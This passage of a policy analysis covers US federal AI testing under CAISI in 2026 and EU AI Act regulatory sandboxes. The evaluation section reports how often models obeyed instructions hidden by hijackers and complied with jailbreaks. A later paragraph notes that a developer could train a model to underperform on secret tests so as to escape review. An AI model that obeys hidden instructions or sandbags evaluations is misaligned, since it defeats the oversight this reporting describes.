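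According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. A normal version might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers would learn little about whether it could. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The company can use the results to improve its product, and the government learns what the model can do. The announcements of 2024 and 2026 do not mention any duty to tell the public.

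| Date | Partner | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Scale AI | Joint research on ways to test models |
| Renegotiated by May 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Testing before and after release |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing before and after release |

A spokesperson confirmed that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST said the changes reflected Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, President Trump's national AI strategy, but did not say what the changes were. NIST also lists 2026 agreements with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

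The centre had testing agreements with five large developers by May 2026, up from two in 2024. Supporters of an innovation role would expect such growth, but a company might well also sign a voluntary agreement to make a compulsory one less likely. Axios noted that a day before the new agreements came out, there were reports that the White House was considering government clearance of models before release.

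The public announcements do not specify a number of days for testing before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does set a limit for a separate voluntary framework, under which a developer can give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order rules out using its section on the framework to create a compulsory licence.

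Outsiders know little about how that framework operates. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The tests behind it are classified, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

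A company that refuses to take part faces no legal penalty, but it may face public pressure. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not joined the government's voluntary reviews by June 2026, and that the White House publicly called on it to submit its models. A company that wants government contracts or friendly policies may find such a request hard to ignore, but the pressure would disappear if a president lost interest in testing.

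That September, Meta and five other companies signed a separate accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These auditors will work for the companies they check, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. The accord does not replace giving a government laboratory access to a model.

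### Published tests of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the centre can test them without an agreement. The table lists five evaluations published between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Published | Chinese model tested | American models in the comparison | Main result |
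|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind the leading American models on software and hacking |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
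| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with a model from about six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (tested jointly with the UK institute) | Leading American models | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack, against 28.5 |

The report on DeepSeek in September 2025 had the strongest political framing. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The evaluation covered 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. One measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's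 safety rules, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Those results are useful warnings for a business choosing a model. Other parts of the report read more like market research. The centre found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and it counted downloads of DeepSeek's models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

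The choice of comparison models affects a reader's impression. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* emphasised that Kimi lagged behind the leading American models, which were closed, so users could not download them. In the centre's own scores, Kimi also beat gpt-oss, a slightly older open-weight model from OpenAI, on seven of eight benchmarks. That comparison would have mattered more to someone who needed to run a model on their own computers.

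By May 2026 the centre was explaining its methods in more detail. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) used a technique from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. The centre treated models as students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

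p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre converted the models' abilities to a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The centre found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

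In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The centre's estimate is probably better, because the centre committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tasks that developers could not easily train on. But a single score hides differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 by 97 per cent to 92 on one mathematics test, and lost to it by 32 per cent to 46 on a hacking test. The centre gave equal weight to mathematics, hacking, software, science and abstract reasoning, and different weights would have changed the gap.

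The same evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of the 2025 finding on cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tested worked on the model. An office that existed only to promote American AI would have had good reason to leave out both results.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 also shows how much test conditions matter. To compare safeguards, the centre ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models on its own servers without any. This is a fair test of what a person gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but less so of Z.ai's own online service, where the centre acknowledged that results might differ.

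In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' testers asked models to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. In another test, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. These results can be read as evidence of an American lead in the competition over AI, or as evidence of danger, since the models most capable of hacking were American, although their developers put safeguards on the public versions.

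### Whether American models got the same scrutiny

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements by May 2026, some on models not yet released. But all five reports in the table are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. Before the conversion, the institute and its British counterpart jointly published results on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

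After the conversion, some of the centre's findings on American models reached the public through the companies. OpenAI described the joint testing in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI credited the work with insights into two new vulnerabilities. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presented the collaboration as a way to protect businesses from AI security risks. The public benefits when a company fixes a flaw, but it cannot tell how serious the remaining flaws are if the company decides what to disclose.

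There are decent reasons for treating the two groups of models differently. American developers give the centre unreleased products in confidence and might stop if it published every weakness. A detailed report could also help attackers exploit a flaw before the company fixed it. Neither reason applies fully to gpt-oss, which anyone can download, or to flaws that a company has already fixed.

The reports on Chinese models also include results for American ones, such as hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the comparison makes the American models' weaknesses easy to miss. The American models answered 8 per cent of malicious requests. That would have been a finding in a report about American models, but it looks favourable next to DeepSeek's 94 per cent.

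Dependence on companies explains only part of the difference, since the UK institute relies on the same developers and still published an awkward result about a named Anthropic model in December 2026. A better explanation is that the AI Action Plan specifically called for publishing on Chinese models, while the 2025 statement set no matching task for American ones. Carson was right that the testing would continue, and the centre's access to models grew. Carvao's worry about public accountability also looks justified, especially since the centre had stopped publishing its test reports by August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

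### A chemistry test made with Scale AI

The centre has continued to work on testing methods. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions, selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level training. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests.

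Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is safe, because a correct answer can help an honest chemist or someone who wants to make a weapon. More worryingly, the models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

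Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government chose chemistry as the subject. This is some evidence that the centre still sets its own priorities when it works with industry, and chemical weapons are among the risks named in the 2025 statement. Fenkell hopes to build similar tests in any other field the government cares about, so Scale has a commercial interest in the benchmark's success. But Scale sells testing rather than the models, and it gains more business if officials take the risks seriously.

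DualChem cannot measure how much a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory, where people also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Researchers call this extra help "uplift" and usually measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. In November 2026 the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance for such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

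## Who directs the US centre and who sees its findings

Formally, the US centre answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. During 2026, two White House officials gained much of the control over it, and the public stopped seeing most of its results. The centre's innovation mandate stayed the same all year, so these events help separate the effect of a mandate from that of what politicians want.

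### Two directors in one spring

The shift began in about April 2026, when Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates the government's work on computer security. The arrangement became public in October, when the news site The Information cited a senior Commerce official, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

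Also in April, Collin Burns became the centre's director and lost the job four days later. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. A director with ties to a company whose models he has to test has a conflict of interest, but officials could have looked into Burns's career before hiring him or kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. His removal so soon looks more like part of the dispute.

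His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and the appointment had reportedly always been temporary, so we can infer little from his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director of the centre while continuing to run the rest of NIST. The centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. An acting director who also runs NIST has little time to argue with the White House about one small division.

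### The order to stop publishing

Officials including Cairncross told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out President Trump's order of 2 June on advanced AI. They feared that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June in Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which is cited in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

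The Journal's unnamed sources also described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that the centre already did. The order does not mention the centre, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. PYMNTS noted that the announcement did not name the centre among the agencies involved.

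The pause either took effect slowly or was incomplete. In July the centre published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both of which included hacking results for American models. Officials may have approved these reports, or the pause may have covered only reports mainly about American models. The centre had published no such reports since its conversion in 2025, so a pause limited to them would have changed little.

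The centre seems to have published no model reports since the two in July. In November the Associated Press described publication as stopped, and the centre's two latest entries on NIST's list of updates are guidance. One is the draft on measuring uplift, which was released on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The other covers how developers should prepare for incidents while training and testing models.

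Guidance can improve many tests, but a hospital or a bank cannot learn from it which model is safe to use. It also embarrasses no company and gives an attacker little help, so either a security motive or a wish to protect the industry could explain why it has survived.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote about the halt on 30 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about it to August. The centre belongs to Lutnick's department, but Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, so he evidently understood that they were making the decisions. The full text is in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

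Budd argued for publishing mostly on innovation grounds. He wrote that open findings help researchers and developers improve their own tests, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had a role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". His letter shows that an innovation mandate can be a reason to publish. Under the president's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so a halt that includes them goes against the administration's strategy for competing with China.

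OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before the Journal's story. Supporters of an innovation role would expect a company to back a testing body it finds useful. OpenAI may also have preferred a laboratory it already knew over an intelligence agency.

### A testing framework that only companies can read

The June order set up a second route for testing American models, alongside the centre's own agreements. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. The final order asks for at most 30 days of access, while an earlier draft asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

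The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the finished version with selected companies. Sources told Axios that officials had no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

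The table compares the order's text in the Federal Register with the accounts that people briefed on the framework gave in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and its companion stories.

| Part of the framework | Public in the June order | Leaked or still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | NSA director decides, using a classified process | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
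| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Handling of models | Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, access logs and limits on which employees can use a model |
| Reviewers | Treasury, NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency design the scheme and consult NIST | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| Trusted partners | Developers and government choose them together | No list; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |
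| Results | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No plan to publish |

The companies that can read the framework include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to the headline of Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A small company can't easily plan a release without knowing the threshold for review. Allied governments had the same problem, and in September the UK institute temporarily lost its early access to new American models.

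Leaving out open models is the part of the framework that most resembles promotion. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a check before release would be especially valuable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meetings. This timing does not prove that he influenced the exclusion, and there is a security argument for concentrating on the most capable models, which are closed.

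Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. Testers then examine nearly the same product that customers will use, but the developer has little time to fix any problems they find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that 30 days might be too short. It added that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or officials defined the covered models too narrowly.

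Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions that include classified material and internal deliberations. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the group had received 132 pages by mid-September, almost all of them blacked out. The pages revealed almost nothing except the names of two officials who took part in the discussions, Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

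The two sides reached an agreement later that month. By early November, Cairncross's office had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has a good reason to keep the tests and the threshold secret, and the June order allows officials to classify both. A developer that knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA used could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework, such as the rules on who can see a model and how they must store it. A White House official acknowledged the difference in August but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By then, officials had shown the framework to several competing companies, which makes it harder to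 justify treating it as an internal document.

### Closer to the president, with little money

The centre's new name came from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September after a summit with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Executive Order 14434 applies to official communications and documents other than statutes (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). The new name moves "Innovation" ahead of "Standards", but NIST kept the centre as industry's main contact. The renaming probably mattered less to the centre's work than the year's other events.

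On 12 October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a more important change: three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. The previous czar, David Sacks, had left in March, so for about half a year nobody had clearly been in charge of AI policy.

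On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. It is consistent with The Information's report, although the two stories could share sources. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer, because Congress has no document to examine and Lutnick remains formally responsible.

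The centre had up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people, well under half the UK institute's technical staff, and leave nothing for computing. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the June order came with no new money. The centre went on testing models after it was instructed in June to pause public reports, and publishing a finished report costs very little, so the small budget does not explain the instruction.

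### Whether the mandate or the White House explains the changes

Some critics told the Associated Press that White House control could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Whatever the motive, the findings have largely been muted. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders could hardly detect this without reports to compare. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly argues that the wider administration's weakening of agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI.

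The White House did not always defer to industry that summer. In June, it asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users and blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Companies lose customers under such limits. The administration seems to have wanted control over advanced models at least as much as it wanted to please their makers.

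National security is a plausible reason for some of the secrecy, since a detailed report on a model without its usual safeguards might help an attacker. But the July reports included hacking results for American models a month after the reported order, apparently without public objection. The UK institute tests many of the same companies' models and publishes findings while withholding sensitive details. A security concern about particular results would justify withholding those details more easily than stopping model reports altogether.

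Other people quoted by the Associated Press thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If they are right, the centre will probably get a permanent director, a larger budget and a defined role in the testing framework. In early November it had no permanent director and no extra money, but the new arrangement was only weeks old.

A testing body can still publish its findings when it is close to the centre of government. The UK institute kept publishing after it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, and Andy Burnham released its bleakest warning himself, which suited his plans. The UK and US bodies moved towards the centre of government within a few months of each other, and what happened to their findings depended on what the leaders there wanted.

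The innovation mandate explains little of this. The centre had the same mission from June 2025 and published three reports on Chinese models under it before June 2026, so something else must have changed. The most likely causes are the alarm over Mythos and the White House's growing control. Political control also better explains the dismissal of Burns and the plan to move the three officials, since neither obviously helps companies innovate. Innovation had more influence on the framework, which is voluntary, allows 30 days instead of 90 and leaves out open models. But that influence came from the president's order, whose stated policy is "to promote AI innovation and security", not from the centre's own mission.

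The centre's mission left it badly placed to resist when Cairncross told it to stop publishing. None of the six tasks Lutnick set in 2025 requires it to tell the public what it finds about American models, so its staff had no legal duty to cite in reply, and Budd could only ask. Congress could create such a duty, and several of the bills and drafts before it deal with testing.

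## Whether EU sandboxes help firms comply or relax the rules

National authorities in the EU have a firmer innovation mandate than the US centre, because the AI Act requires them to run regulatory sandboxes. How much this threatens their oversight depends on which kind of sandbox the Act created. Some sandboxes only advise firms on how to comply, while others, like the FCA's, can also waive particular rules, which is a much bigger threat.

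### The Act's innovation chapter

The rules are in Articles 57 to 63 of the Act. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended four of these articles and added Article 60a.

| Article | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 57 | The duty to set up sandboxes and the main rules for running them |
| 58 | The Commission's power to write detailed common rules |
| 59 | Reuse of personal data in sandboxes for certain public-interest projects |
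| 60 and 60a | Tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox |
| 61 | Consent of the people who take part in such tests |
| 62 | Help for small firms, including priority access to sandboxes |
| 63 | Simpler quality-management rules for small firms |

The amended text of Article 57 in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* lists five aims for sandboxes: legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, learning by regulators, and faster access to the market. Protecting the public is not on the list, though the first aim is about complying with the Act. Another paragraph of the article requires officials to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during each project.

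A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, it sends a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six, and participants must give informed consent. This route originally covered listed uses such as hiring, and the Omnibus extended it to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for AI in cars and aircraft, provided they first notify the Commission of their safeguards.

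Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for projects of substantial public interest in fields such as health, transport and the environment, and only when anonymous data would be inadequate. Participants must keep the personal data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards, and they must not use it to make decisions about the people concerned.

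The help for small firms includes one lasting relaxation of the rules. Companies that sell high-risk AI need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Before July 2026, only microenterprises could use a simplified version. The Omnibus extended this option to all small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked companies, provided the level of protection stays the same. But a small firm can sell a tool that is used to judge millions of people, so a firm's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is.

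### A hiring tool in a national sandbox

A company with 30 employees might build software to rank job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk. The company would have to manage the tool's risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it. If it didn't know how to show that its training data was good enough, it could apply to its national sandbox. Article 57 outlines the process that follows, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft from December 2025, proposed the details.

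The company is eligible because its tool is not yet on sale. Officials then consider how mature, innovative and useful to the public the tool is, whether the company needs their help, and what they would learn from the project. Small firms pay only exceptional costs. Under the draft, the authority had three months to decide, and a rejected applicant could appeal.

Next, the company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. The plan sets an end date, lists the legal requirements they will examine (in this case data quality and human oversight), and sets out how the company will report serious incidents. Job applications contain personal data, so the data protection authority has to be involved. Article 59 does not cover a private hiring tool, so the company needs another legal basis for using old applications.

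The first test uses 2,000 past applications, half from men and half from equally qualified women. The tool shortlists 200 of the men and 130 of the women. The company finds that the tool penalises career breaks and retrains it. The retrained tool shortlists 190 men and 180 women. Officials then allow a trial with one employer, whose recruiters see the rankings but read every application themselves. Applicants must consent to the trial, and some may worry that they won't get the job if they refuse, so the plan should let them refuse without the recruiters knowing.

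Suppose instead that retraining had not narrowed the gap. The authority could temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation, and would have to inform the AI Office if it did. Because a suspension would not ban the tool, the company could still leave the sandbox, decide for itself that the tool complied, and start selling it. But the authority would know about the problem and would keep all its usual powers to act against the product.

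If the project goes well, the company can ask for written proof of what it did. It also receives an exit report, which the draft required within two months. The report describes the legal questions, how the company and officials resolved them, and any serious incidents.

The company must still complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the Act's requirements. An outside organisation called a notified body does this for some products, but the maker of a hiring tool does it alone, so the exit report becomes part of the company's own evidence. If a market surveillance authority later examines the tool, it must take the report "positively into account" under Article 57.

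### What the company is excused from

| Rule | Position in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Fines under the AI Act | None, if the company keeps to the plan and terms and follows guidance in good faith |
| Fines under other laws, such as data protection | None, if the authority for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance on complying |
| Compensation for people harmed by the tests | The company remains liable |
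| The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The company must meet them before it sells the tool, once they apply |
| The authority's powers to investigate and correct | Unchanged |

The AI Act's promise not to fine firms in sandboxes protects them less than it seems to, because most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a product on the market or into use, and a sandbox project normally ends before that. The promise matters more for products already on sale that their makers are changing substantially, which the Commission's draft also allowed into sandboxes. But it is unclear whether the promise applies to them, because Article 57 makes it only to "prospective providers", while the preceding sentence, on liability, also covers existing providers.

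Companies may gain more from the promise of protection from fines under other laws. Data protection law applies as soon as a company trains its software on personal data, and fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is doubtful whether the AI Act can stop a data protection authority from imposing these fines, because the Act also provides that, apart from Article 59, it does not affect data protection law.

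There is a case for both promises. A company that fears a fine will hide its mistakes from officials, and it has good reason to follow their guidance if ignoring it means losing its protection. People harmed by a test can still claim compensation, although a rejected applicant may never find out that the software was at fault.

Article 57's paragraph on suspending tests requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". They must stay within the law, and significant risks must still be adequately mitigated. But an official has to judge whether a risk is significant and whether another month of retraining might fix it. In a close case, that objective gives the official a legal reason to let the test continue. The paragraph has no matching instruction to prefer caution when officials are unsure.

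### Spain's sandbox and the missed deadline

In August 2025, Ahern found that Spain was the only one of the 27 member states with a working AI sandbox. Five others were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Marcelin still used this count in a briefing written after the Commission's draft, and no later count seems to have replaced it. The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should make progress easier to follow.

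Spain launched its pilot in 2022, before the Act became law, and opened the sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish authority, AESIA, drew on this experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines help protection as well as innovation because thousands of firms can read them, far more than the few that can join a sandbox. They also support the claim that regulators learn from working with companies.

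The guidelines are weaker evidence that the 12 systems became safer. Better evidence would include how many of them had to change, whether officials suspended any tests, and what happened to the people the systems were tried on. Article 57 requires authorities to report every year on incidents as well as good practice, starting one year after a sandbox opens, and to publish at least an extract. If those reports describe only successes, readers will learn little from them about whether sandboxes protect people.

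The original deadline for having a sandbox was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, about two years after Ahern's count. Spain took about three years from launching its pilot to opening, so a country that started from nothing in 2025 could easily miss the new deadline too, unless it joins another country's sandbox. The Act allows this if the shared sandbox covers both countries equally well.

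The same law also postponed the duties that sandboxes are supposed to explain. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), these duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on the same day. Firms now get four months in between, which is still very short. Because the draft allows three months for decisions on applications, a company that applied on 2 August 2027 might not hear back until November, a month before it had to comply.

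Even a binding duty to run a sandbox had little effect at first, since most member states had not announced a plan for one a year before the original deadline. According to the Omnibus, late technical standards and slow national preparations have made the Act harder to comply with. Countries without a sandbox were failing to promote innovation, and the slow preparations were also delaying the Act's protections.

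### The common rules adopted in November 2026

The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The original deadline for opening sandboxes had passed three months earlier.

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, had commented on the draft in March, objecting to choosing projects partly by their "economic viability", which the Act does not mention and which authorities might find impossible to judge. The objection is also relevant to the dual mandate, because a regulator that picks firms for their commercial prospects is acting rather like an investor. The recitals of the final regulation, which explain its purpose, mention a project's maturity and its contribution to competitiveness but not its viability.

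The recitals also define innovation more broadly than the draft did. A system can now count as innovative because it has better safeguards for fundamental rights or performs more safely. Authorities that use this criterion can promote innovation by selecting firms that are trying to solve a safety problem. This would make it easier to promote innovation and improve safety together than a rule that rewarded only new products.

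The EDPS also wanted the regulation to state that sandbox projects outside Article 59 still need a valid legal basis for using personal data. The final recitals do not state this, so a start-up might wrongly assume that joining a sandbox is a sufficient legal basis. It also asked for clearer cooperation between the sandbox authority and bodies that protect fundamental rights, since the authority may have to stop a test because of risks to those rights. Under the final recitals, such bodies should be involved "as appropriate", which leaves each authority a lot of discretion.

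### Choosing the most lenient sandbox

Marcelin warns that firms might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. The final rules let any company covered by the Act apply if it meets the conditions, so the maker of the hiring tool could apply in another country. The rules are also meant to get authorities to recognise each other's results. A lenient authority's report could therefore help a product in countries whose officials would have demanded more changes.

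The Commission has responded by standardising the process. Under its draft, authorities had to take common templates into account. Under the final recitals, which are firmer, they should apply the templates and adjust them only where strictly necessary. This will stop countries from inventing very different procedures, but it can't make officials equally demanding. Two authorities could fill in the same form about the hiring tool even if one had insisted on retraining and the other had accepted the first version.

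Companies do not yet gain much from a lenient sandbox. Even the most lenient one in Europe cannot approve a product or exempt it from the AI Act's requirements once it is on sale, and authorities elsewhere can still investigate it. Few firms would go abroad and work in another language for a more favorable exit report.

The same limits may keep firms away. Ahern names capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies as the three main challenges for AI sandboxes. If governments respond by offering exemptions or quicker approval, more firms will apply, but firms will have a stronger reason to look for the most lenient authority. Common templates would then be a much weaker safeguard than they are now.

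### Taking staff from enforcement

Sandboxes and enforcement rely on the same few experts. The AI Act tells member states to give their authorities sufficient resources but does not provide the money. If each project took a quarter of one expert's time, a sandbox with 12 projects, like Spain's, would occupy three experts. A large regulator could probably manage this, but an authority with five AI experts would have two left for all its other work.

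Understaffing could also affect tests outside sandboxes. Where national law allows silent approval, an authority too busy to read a company's testing plan approves it by default after 30 days. A busy sandbox might therefore look successful while riskier tests elsewhere go ahead unexamined. Authorities could easily publish the number of plans approved this way, which would be a useful warning sign.

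The rules give authorities some ways to limit the workload and cost of sandboxes. They can cap the number of projects at what they can handle, share a sandbox with another country, use outside testing facilities, and charge larger companies the actual cost of taking part. But small firms get priority and usually pay nothing, and they are also the most likely to need a lot of help.

Some of the time officials spend on a sandbox also helps enforcement. An official who has seen a hiring tool penalise career breaks will know what to ask the next company that sells a hiring tool. The delay to the high-risk duties makes this more plausible, because sandbox work will take staff away from few cases about stand-alone high-risk systems before December 2027. Authorities that open a sandbox early can train their staff before enforcement starts, while those that wait until August 2027 will be setting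 one up just as they need people for their first investigations.

### Mistaking an exit report for approval

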